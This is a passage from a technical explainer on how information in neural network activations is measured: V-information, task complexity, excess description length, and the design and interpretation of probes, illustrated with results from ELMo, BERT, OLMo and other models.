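Xu and colleagues include the reader in their definition of information. Let V be the family of prediction rules that a reader can use, such as all linear probes of a certain kind. A rule f takes an observation x and returns a probability for every possible value of Y, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the value y. If y is correct, the rule's loss is −log₂ f[x](y) bits. The loss is 0 bits if the rule gave y a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave 0.5, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01.

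The V-entropy is the lowest average cost that rules in the family can reach or approach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

E stands for the average over all pairs of x and y, weighted by how often they occur, and "inf" for the lower limit. The symbol ∅ means that the reader observes nothing, so H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average cost for a reader who has to give the same probabilities every time. V-information is the saving that the observation makes possible:

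I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a bell-shaped error of fixed width, it becomes a version of R², the share of the variation in the data that a regression explains.

The definition requires that a reader be able to ignore the observation. Whenever a rule in V can return certain probabilities, V must also contain a rule that returns those probabilities for every observation. Otherwise, a reader forced to base her forecast on something irrelevant, such as the length of a landmark's name, might do worse than with no observation, and V-information could be negative. The requirement keeps V-information from falling below zero, and V-information is zero when X and Y are unrelated. Most regressions and networks meet the requirement, since setting the weights on the input to zero makes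 their output the same for every observation.

A larger family can only lower each of the two entropies, but their difference can rise or fall, because a stronger reader may also guess better without the observation.

V-information can differ by direction, which is why the formula has an arrow. Mutual information is symmetric, so two primes carry as much information about their product as the product carries about them. But multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, while finding the factors of 8,051 takes longer, and for primes of several hundred digits no known method is practical. For a reader limited to fast algorithms, V-information is therefore much higher from the primes to their product than in reverse. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case, in which language models learn English text better in its normal order than backwards, although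 the total Shannon information is the same in both orders.

Computation can also create V-information. Suppose X is an encrypted message, t decrypts it, and V is a family of ordinary text classifiers, none of which can decrypt anything. A reader limited to V gets almost no information about Y from the encrypted message, I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0, but much more from the decrypted text t(X). The data processing inequality, which holds for a reader with unlimited computing power, fails for this one because t performs a computation that no classifier in V can. The layers of a neural network can likewise perform computations that a probe reading their activations could not.

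### One bit or none

A linear probe faced this kind of problem with the two activations a and b in the earlier landmark example, and V-information quantifies it. Let X consist of two independent fair bits, x₁ and x₂, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Y has an entropy of 1 bit and X fully determines it, so the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit.

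Now limit the reader to logistic regression on the two bits. Such a rule computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Without an observation, the best it can do is to give both values a probability of one half, at a cost of 1 bit. With the two bits, it faces four equally likely cases:

| x₁, x₂ | Y | Score | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | c | log₂(1 + e^(c)) |
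| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + c | log₂(1 + e^(−w₂−c)) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + c | log₂(1 + e^(−w₁−c)) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c | log₂(1 + e^(w₁+w₂+c)) |

The four exponents in the last column add up to zero for any w₁, w₂ and c. The function log₂(1 + e^z) curves upwards, so its average over the four exponents is at least its value at their mean, 0, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. No choice of weights gets the average loss below 1 bit, so the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0.

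Suppose the same reader also receives the product x₁x₂. It can now use the score 2kx₁ + 2kx₂ − 4kx₁x₂ − k, which equals k when the bits differ and −k when they match. The log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)) in all four cases, or 0.45 bits for k = 1 and 0.01 bits for k = 5. It approaches zero as k grows, so the V-information approaches 1 bit. The mutual information stays at 1 bit because the product is a function of the two bits.

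The result of exactly zero depends on how the family is defined. Another reader might draw a straight line between the cases and then report how often Y was 1 on each side. If the line separates (0, 0) from the other three cases, this reader can predict Y with certainty on one side and correctly two times in three on the other, which gives it 0.31 bits. Both readers are "linear" in the everyday sense, so a claim that a linear reader can extract something needs to include the exact form of the rule.

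Researchers estimate V-information by training a probe to find the best rule it can and measuring its average loss on new examples. Hewitt and colleagues did this for ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings. They used linear probes to predict each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, such as subject or object. Compared with the word's embedding, the first layer gave 0.99 more bits and the second only 0.81 more. Computation can evidently make a property harder to read as well as easier, although these figures don't show whether the second layer lost information or only rearranged it. Researchers disagree about which family to choose for a probe.

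V-information also doesn't measure how many examples a reader needs, because it is defined by the best rule in V, whether or not a reader could find that rule with the data available.

### The length of what must be added

We can also compare readers by how much each would have to add to a network to get the right answers from it. This approach builds on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can compute the first million digits of π, so their complexity is low even though they look patternless.

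*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from strings to tasks, in order to settle a dispute about how language models acquire their abilities. A model first goes through pre-training on a vast amount of general text, then post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with people.

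Supporters had offered evidence that seemed hard to compare. Some had adapted models with only 1,000 examples, some had changed less than 1% of the weights, and others had written a careful prompt without changing any weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat each method as a program that runs the model, and compare the programs' lengths.

They define a task T as a set of possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. Let δ be the score that a program has to reach. The complexity of the task at that level is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches it:

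C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it may also use a model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

For example, if the shortest program that solves 90% of a set of mathematics problems were a billion bits long without access to the model and ten thousand bits long with it, the model would contain nearly a billion bits of information about solving those problems at that level.

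No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work. Each program consisted of a Python script and the data it needed, which could be examples for a prompt, examples for fine-tuning, or new weights to add to the model. They used the model to compress the examples, so text to which the model already assigned high probability took few bits. The tasks included grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and English-to-French translation.

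| Model and stage | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-32B, pre-trained | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| OLMo3-32B, pre-trained | GSM8K | About 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| OLMo3-7B, pre-trained | Translation | 3,992 bits | 34.43, up from 22.63 (BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations) |
| OLMo3-7B, pre-trained | GSM8K | About 5 million bits | 67.6%, its maximum |
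| SmolLM3, pre-trained | GSM8K | About 5 × 10¹⁰ bits | 58.4%, its maximum |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | GSM8K | About 10⁴ bits | Close to its maximum of 82.8% |

Without any help, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. No program raised OLMo3-7B above 1.1% when its weights were random. Unlike mutual information, this measure therefore distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10⁴ bits improved the scores of OLMo3-7B and SmolLM3 only a little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to achieve it.

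The results also bear on two earlier objections to the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) had found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning, which seemed to show that the knowledge was not already in the model. But whether it counts as already there can depend on the score required. For OLMo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits was enough to reach 72.2%, and another 6.2 points took a program about 275 times as long. Chen and colleagues (2025) had counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining the model's last linear layer could extract it, and found that reasoning tasks needed more. In the comparison of program lengths, their method produced neither short programs nor high scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict the hypothesis to knowledge that a linear reader can extract.

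### What the program lengths leave out

The programs are short partly because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count the code of the Python libraries that the scripts rely on. They do count the script that runs a model with no added examples, which takes 2,952 bits, so the step to 72.2% took about 1,400 bits more. In theory, a different choice of programming language or libraries changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant could easily be larger than 4,358 bits. The figures are therefore better for comparing models and tasks than as absolute amounts.

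Some of the improvement may also come from learning what form an answer should take. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that models learn a required format from very little data, which produces a quick early gain before any new ability develops. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, since a model that lacked only the format already had the ability. It also means that the unaided models' low scores are weak evidence of what they encode.

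All the measured lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter, undiscovered program may exist. The bound for pre-trained SmolLM3 is probably very loose. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits in total. The program that reached its maximum is as long as the model, so it presumably stored a complete set of retrained weights. The training data for GSM8K compress to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that contained these data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same weights with less than a thousandth of the length. The measured length therefore seems to reflect the methods the researchers tried more than how inaccessible SmolLM3's abilities were.

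There is also a simpler explanation for part of the drop after post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and for their test of instruction following. The models may have learned something about these tasks at that stage, in which case the short programs didn't only bring out what the models had learned in pre-training. To separate the two effects, the researchers added tests on translation and one other language task.

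Nobody has measured C(T_δ), the complexity of the task without a model, which would require finding the shortest program that solves grade-school mathematics from scratch. The amount of information that a model contains about the task, I(T_δ; θ), has therefore been defined but not calculated. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that this quantity could help judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier, but for now such a judgement would have to rest on the formula's conditional term, the complexity of the task given the model.

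Even with a number, the formula can give strange results because it ignores how long a program takes to run. The AlphaZero system learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and a training method, both of which are simple to describe. Given enough computing time, a short program could repeat the whole process. By the definition, superhuman play therefore has low complexity, and the trained network can contain hardly any information about the game. Finzi and colleagues say that a conclusion like this is clearly wrong. Encryption leads to the same problem. A program that breaks RSA by trying every possible factor is a few lines long, but with a real key it would never finish in practice.

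Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only programs that finish within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the average surprise remaining in the data. The length of this program, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that a reader with that much time can learn. The remaining surprise, the time-bounded entropy, is whatever still looks random to that reader.

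The difference is largest for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that seems patternless. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a secure generator, the time-bounded entropy for any reasonably fast reader without the seed is close to the full length of the output, while the epiplexity is close to nothing. Their proof describes what happens as seeds grow longer, so the numbers are only an illustration. A reader who has the seed can predict every bit of the same string, even with a computer no faster than the other reader's.

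Finding such a key can be far harder than using it, and task complexity doesn't count that effort either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the finished program, not the search that produced it or the examples available for that search, which numbered 395,000 for GSM8K. If a model answers a certain question only after a password of 64 random bits, the shortest program that gets the answer is barely longer than an ordinary script, since it only has to include the password. A reader who knows the password gets the answer in one attempt, while a reader who doesn't needs about 9 × 10¹⁸ attempts on average, which would take nearly 300,000 years at a million attempts per second.

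Donoway and colleagues measure something closer to a particular reader's situation, namely how much a model absorbs from a set of labelled examples under a given training method. For each example, they record how many bits the correct label costs under the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. From the total they subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

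EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n · L_test

Excess description length (EDL) is Σℓ_i − n·L_test, where ℓ_i is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th label, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average number of bits the trained model needs per label on new examples. Suppose two models start out guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions, and after 100 examples both need 0.1 bits per question. The first needs 1 bit for each of its first two labels and 0.1 bits for each of the other 98, so its EDL is 2 + 9.8 − 10 = 1.8 bits. The second needs 1 bit for each of its first 60 labels and 0.1 bits for each of the other 40, so its EDL is 60 + 4 − 10 = 54 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model needed hardly any new information, as one would expect if the ability was latent.

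One example can be enough when a model only has to work out which of its abilities to use. "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem", and a single labelled example shows which kind the questioner wants. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to language models, reports that a few bits in one example can often bring a model to a large part of its maximum performance if the capability is already present. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close as much as half of the gap between the performance of a pre-trained model and that of a fine-tuned one.

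EDL also depends on the training method. Changing the learning rate, which determines how far each example moves the weights, can change the value for the same model and data. Donoway and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. But it also makes a single measurement harder to interpret, because a high value may mean either that the model lacked the ability or that another method would have brought it out with far fewer examples.

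## Does a successful probe find knowledge or supply it?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so when it predicts a property correctly, its success may come from information in the network's activations, from what the probe learned in training, or from both. Much of the dispute over how to tell these apart concerns grammar, where people already know the right answers.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Their procedure has four steps, which are much the same for any probe:

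1. Collect examples with known labels. Hewitt and Liang trained on 39,832 sentences in which every word had one of 45 tags.
2. Run the network on each sentence without changing its weights, and record the activation vector h for each word at one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict each word's tag from h alone.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

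The matrix A has one row of weights for each tag. A tag's score is its row multiplied by h, plus its entry in b. Softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Training adjusts only A and b. A small MLP is a more flexible probe. It first computes hidden units g(W₁h), where g replaces negative numbers with zero, and then applies the linear formula to those units instead of h.

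Both linear and flexible probes can mislead. A linear probe misses a property that depends on a nonlinear combination of activations, such as the exclusive-or of two bits. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole sentence, a flexible probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples. High accuracy would then be weak evidence that ELMo itself distinguishes nouns from verbs.

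### Testing a probe on random labels

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train the same kind of probe a second time on a control task. They give each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "love" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

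In an invented example, two probes classify 1,000 test words as nouns or verbs. Both tags are equally common, and 100 of the words did not occur in training. Probe A reads a direction in the activations along which nouns score higher than verbs. Probe B identifies the word and looks up its most common tag in training.

| | Familiar words right (of 900) | New words right (of 100) | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
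|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 828 | 92 | 92% | About 50% | About 42 points |
| Probe B | 870 | 50 | 92% | 95% | −3 points |

Probe B misses 30 familiar words because they appear in their less common role, like "love" as a verb in a text that mostly uses it as a noun. On the control task, each word keeps the same random tag in every context, so Probe B gets all 900 familiar words right. Probe A's result supports the claim that the activations mark nouns in a way that many words share, while Probe B's supports only the claim that the activations identify the word.

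The real probes differed in the same way, though less sharply. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units had 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units barely changed its accuracy on the real tags (97.2%) but lowered its accuracy on the random ones to 80.6%.

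The large MLP often mistook a singular name ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for a plural one. Based on these errors, Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name into a distinction that ELMo did not encode.

Selectivity also depends on the activations, however, because they affect how easily a probe can memorise random tags. The same linear probe had 71.2% accuracy on random tags with ELMo's first layer but 65.2% with the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. It would have ranked as the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels. That assumption is wrong because a word's random tag depends on which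 word it is, and the activations carry that information.

Researchers still use control tasks but now often design them to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch it into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

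A control of this kind rules out only one explanation for a probe's success. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. That claim is too strong if the input also reveals the answer in some way the control did not cover.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to weakening probes at all. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between the activations R and the tag T. Any probe provides a lower bound:

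I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

H_q(T|R) is the average number of bits needed to encode the correct tag using the probe's predictions. In the English data, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits, so the activations carried at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe that left 0.5 bits would have established only 3.11. On this view, a probe can learn the task only from activations that contain the answer, so asking whether it found the structure or learned the task poses a false choice.

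They also argue that control tasks favour the wrong probes. The best solution to a random-label task is a look-up table with no trained weights, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. But knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, such as learning its words.

They accept an awkward consequence of their argument. As long as no two sentences produce the same activations, BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how fully an English sentence determines its parts of speech. That is a fact about English, so the result would be the same for any network that gives different sentences different activations.

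Pimentel and colleagues tested 11 languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best one. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For grammatical relations, BERT was ahead in all 11 languages, by at most 12% of the labels' entropy. For parts of speech, it was ahead in only five, by less than 9%, and its estimated gain in the other six was slightly negative. The true gain in mutual information cannot be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Even their best probes were therefore imperfect, and the estimates measure what those probes could extract.

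The lower bound still holds despite this criticism, because if a strong probe succeeds on new examples, the information is in the activations. But Hewitt and colleagues answered in 2021 that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing, because it does not measure how much a network's processing makes a property easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues had themselves urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

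### Counting the probe's effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags. She sends the first small block without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per tag for K possible tags. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end:

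L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ ℓ_i

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, and ℓ_i is the number of bits needed to encode the tags in each later block i using the probe trained on the blocks before it. Excess description length starts from a similar sum. If a simple regularity links activations to tags, the probe learns it early and most of the tags take few bits to encode. A second method directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

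For ELMo's first layer, an MLP's accuracy was only modestly higher on real tags (97.5%) than on random ones (91.9%). But encoding the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470, including the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Sending the tags block by block instead took 96 and 515 kilobits. The two methods agree because a regularity that a small probe can express can also be learned from few examples. Voita and Titov found that these lengths were stable across ten probe settings, whereas earlier researchers who relied on accuracy alone had to tune the probe's size by hand. Researchers must still choose a family of probes and a way to train them, as Hewitt and colleagues note.

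Selectivity and description length can rank the same activations differently. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer has a selectivity of 31.4 points, against 26.0 for the first. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggested that the second layer may represent parts of speech at least as well as the first, despite its lower accuracy. By description length the first layer is better, since encoding the tags takes 85 kilobits with its activations and 103 with the second layer's. Selectivity favours activations from which words are hard to memorise, while description length favours activations that allow the tags to be encoded in fewer bits, even if they do so by identifying the word.

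Hewitt and colleagues dealt with word identity directly by giving it to the probe. In conditional probing, one probe receives a baseline B, such as the word's embedding, together with the activations φ. Another receives the baseline and a row of zeros:

gain = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

Subtracting B's score from the score of φ alone would not measure what φ adds to B. Suppose embeddings determine the tags of 90 words in 100, and a layer encodes only the tags of the other 10. Probed alone, the layer would score far below the embeddings, although the two together give every tag.

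Simple subtraction gives ELMo's first layer 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the embedding, and its second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the deeper layers. Most of what faded was already available from the embedding, and what the network had added from context persisted into much deeper layers.

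### Can symmetry decide which probes to allow?

None of these remedies says which family of probes to start from. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the answer. Imagine two language models that give every possible next token the same score on every input. Their final-layer activations may still differ, because a model can rotate, stretch or shift them and undo the change when it computes the scores. Lee and Kondor prove that, if neither model has redundant dimensions, no other difference is possible:

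h′ = Mh + c

M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. They argue that a property shouldn't count as readable in one of these models but not the other. So for every probe on h, the probe family should contain one that gives the same scores on h′.

They also require the family of probes to be simple, meaning that a fixed number of coefficients describes every probe and the sum of two probes is also in the family. The only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some maximum degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 also allows products of two activations.

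A probe's ability to multiply features matters when the property it tests for has the form of an exclusive-or. In Lee and Kondor's synthetic exclusive-or test, linear probes stayed at chance (50.1%) and quadratic probes were always right. Subject-verb agreement also has this form, because it depends on whether the two words match in number. In three small language models, a linear step that combined linear probes' scores for the two words reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, while a step that could multiply those scores reached 0.901 to 0.955.

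The derivation doesn't fix the probe's degree, and a quadratic probe is far from simple. For a yes-or-no property and 4,096 activations, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic one has about 8.4 million. In the agreement experiment, the unrestricted quadratic step did worse than the one limited to a single product, apparently because it overfitted. Symmetry doesn't rule out MLPs, because their first layer of weights can absorb a rotation or a shift. Only the requirement about adding probes rules them out, and the single-product probes that did best don't strictly meet it. The proof also covers only the final layer, whereas many probes read earlier ones.

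In the earlier example, where a landmark is in Paris when two activations a and b are equal, a quadratic probe is therefore a reasonable way to read out whether the landmark is in Paris, and the activations do contain that information. But the probe performs the multiplication, so its success is not evidence that the network ever multiplies the activations itself.

### When the input gives the answer away

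Even a simple and selective probe may succeed without detecting what it was meant to detect. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of probes meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Liu and colleagues reported that such a probe scored 69.8, where 50 is chance, on Wikipedia texts from before and after a cutoff date. But Das and colleagues had shown that a classifier with no access to the model can also separate texts split by date, because they differ in topic and style. On sets drawn from the same source, with texts that a model had seen once or twice, the probe scored 54.0 and 51.9.

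Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to report every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a stated set of simple inputs already achieves without the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

U = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, and tested how well its activations predict a quantity that depends on how much a gene varies between cells. The probe had an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But a prediction based only on how thoroughly each cell had been measured had an R² of 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered 57% of the remaining gap in one case and 52% in the other, so the two results are nearly equivalent.

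Some published claims about language models hold up better than others under this test. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. As a baseline, fragments of two to four letters from a place's name predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, presumably because spelling reflects language and region. The probes still close 63% to 77% of the remaining gap for places in the world and the United States. For places within New York City, the same baseline scores 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no evidence of a city map. Chen and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the text of the conversations got 92% to 98%, since the role-played users had been written to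 reveal these attributes.

A floor depends on which simple inputs the researcher chooses, and a better predictor using those inputs would raise it. Garg also had to set the ceiling to 1 for the language models, so the shares are approximate. The correction is uncertain too. When Braun tested for contamination with a corrected probe, one result seemed significant at p = 0.0075. Once he allowed for the variation in his estimate of the correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and he drew no conclusion.

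### Untrained networks and unfitted probes

In another comparison, Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's design and word embeddings but replaced the weights in its upper layers with random ones. A linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech, against 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers, so accuracy alone showed little effect of training. Selectivity was lower for the random layers (20.6 points), which suggests that probes on them relied more on recognising words. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, training clearly improved accuracy, from 79.9% for the random layers to 89.7% for ELMo's first trained layer.

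Random weights differ from trained ones in many ways, so Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, copied single properties of trained weights into random networks. They measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in image-recognition networks. Copying the directions a layer's weights respond to raised recovery in 11 of 13 models, while copying how strongly the weights amplify those directions tended to lower it. They also tried different decoders. Larger ones recovered more from layers that compress their input, but whether trained or random weights allowed better recovery stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases. Comparisons between networks may therefore depend less on the choice of probe than absolute scores do.

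Lee and Kondor trained probes for properties such as toxicity and sentiment on Qwen-7B, then moved them to Mistral-7B with a map fitted on unlabelled texts. The AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.972 on Mistral and from 0.511 to 0.632 on a randomly initialised network, which served as a control. Because the probes were not trained on labelled activations from Mistral, they could not have learned the tasks there, though they had learned them from Qwen's activations.

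Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, go further and don't fit the probe's direction at all. They draw 256 random directions before training starts and never change them. At several points in training, they measure how well the activations along each direction predict the size of the finished network's error on an example. For a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the average R² on new examples rose from 0.028 to 0.064. In image classification, the average R² stayed near its starting level.

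To compute R², the researchers still fit a curve that predicts the error from each direction's single number. But the direction stays fixed, so they can attribute a change in accessibility to the network's representation rather than to a probe finding a better direction. A random direction recovers little information, however, with an R² of only 0.064. Learned linear probes sometimes showed a different trend over the same training, so whether the information became more accessible can depend on the probe.

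### What a result licenses, and for which reader

If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations at that layer carry information about the property, in a form that this family of probes can use after training on that many labels. This shows that the information is extractable by someone who already has labels for similar cases, which is a big advantage. It doesn't show whether a person without labels, or the network's own later layers, could use the information. Concluding that the network worked out the property also requires a score clearly above what the input's surface features and an untrained network allow. A simpler probe can do less of that work itself.

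A failed probe shows much less. Braun, following a survey by Belinkov, notes that when a linear probe fails, we learn only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen point. One example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found that a linear probe could not reliably tell whether a square was black, white or empty. Garg points out that its accuracy of 74% is lower than the 80% one gets from knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all later flips. Nanda and colleagues then asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe was right 99% of the time. A disc is black exactly when "it belongs to the player to move" and "black is to move" are both true or both false, so its colour again depends on whether two bits are equal. The network had encoded the board, and the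 first linear probe failed because of how the researchers had labelled the squares.

A probe can also fail because it has too few examples. *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) derives a condition under which a linear probe is stable. The error in estimating the main directions of the activations must be smaller than the gap that separates those directions from the rest. In Huang's synthetic data, the probe became unreliable below roughly 500 examples. A probe's score may also fall because the data contain less to find. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on studies with noisier measurements. For one quantity, the noise lowered the highest R² a probe could reach from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's actual R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share it recovered was 78% before and 82% after, so the lower score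 doesn't indicate that the network failed.

Success with a weak probe is therefore better evidence that the network already held the knowledge than success with a strong one. Failure is better evidence that the knowledge can't be extracted if the probe was strong and had plenty of data. Even then, it is evidence only about methods similar to that probe, since an MLP would also fail on properly encrypted activations that anyone with the key could read.

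## Must the network itself use what a reader can extract?

A probe reads a layer's activations from outside the network, but later layers also extract information from those activations every time the network runs, because they compute their outputs from what earlier layers produced. Some philosophers hold that the network's own use of the information is what matters, and that a network doesn't represent something merely because an outsider can extract it.

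An older, purely informational theory requires less. On this theory, representing something is just carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), nothing special would then prevent language models from representing the world, since probes can show that their activations carry information about it. But that standard is very easy to meet. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations even in an untrained transformer, so its activations would represent everything that the prompt determines.

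### The later layers as reader

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network at one layer. The upstream part turns an input into an activation vector, and the downstream part turns that vector into an output. Activations represent a property of the input if they meet three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations bear information about the property.
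- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. A probe that outputs "verb" from BERT's activations would not be enough to confirm this explanation, because the downstream layers must also process the sentence as though "waltzes" were a verb. It is hard even to describe the mistake with an informational theory, because in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of "information", activations can carry the information that a word is a verb only if it is one.

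Harding presents the criteria as components that different theories of representation can specify differently. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions for representation and leaves open whether they are necessary. The conditions are that an internal state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit that information, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances.

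The second condition, exploitability, requires that the system be able to use the information it contains. A driver can exploit a map of Toronto if she can use what it shows to find her way, but not if she can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink because nothing she does depends on that information.

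Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion because the accuracy of a representation does not determine whether its user succeeds. A driver who confuses north and south will reliably get lost even with a perfect map, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets.

To find out whether a network can exploit some piece of information, Yetman recommends using small, simple probes. Yetman argues that if a child can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt, an adult surely can too, and likewise that if a small probe can decode the information, the much larger network can exploit it. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of the property, while the later layers of a finished network have the weights from their own training. The probe's success suggests that those layers could learn to read the information, but not that they can read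 it now. Yetman also says that settling the question in a particular case will probably require interventions, which are a better test.

### Same information, different errors

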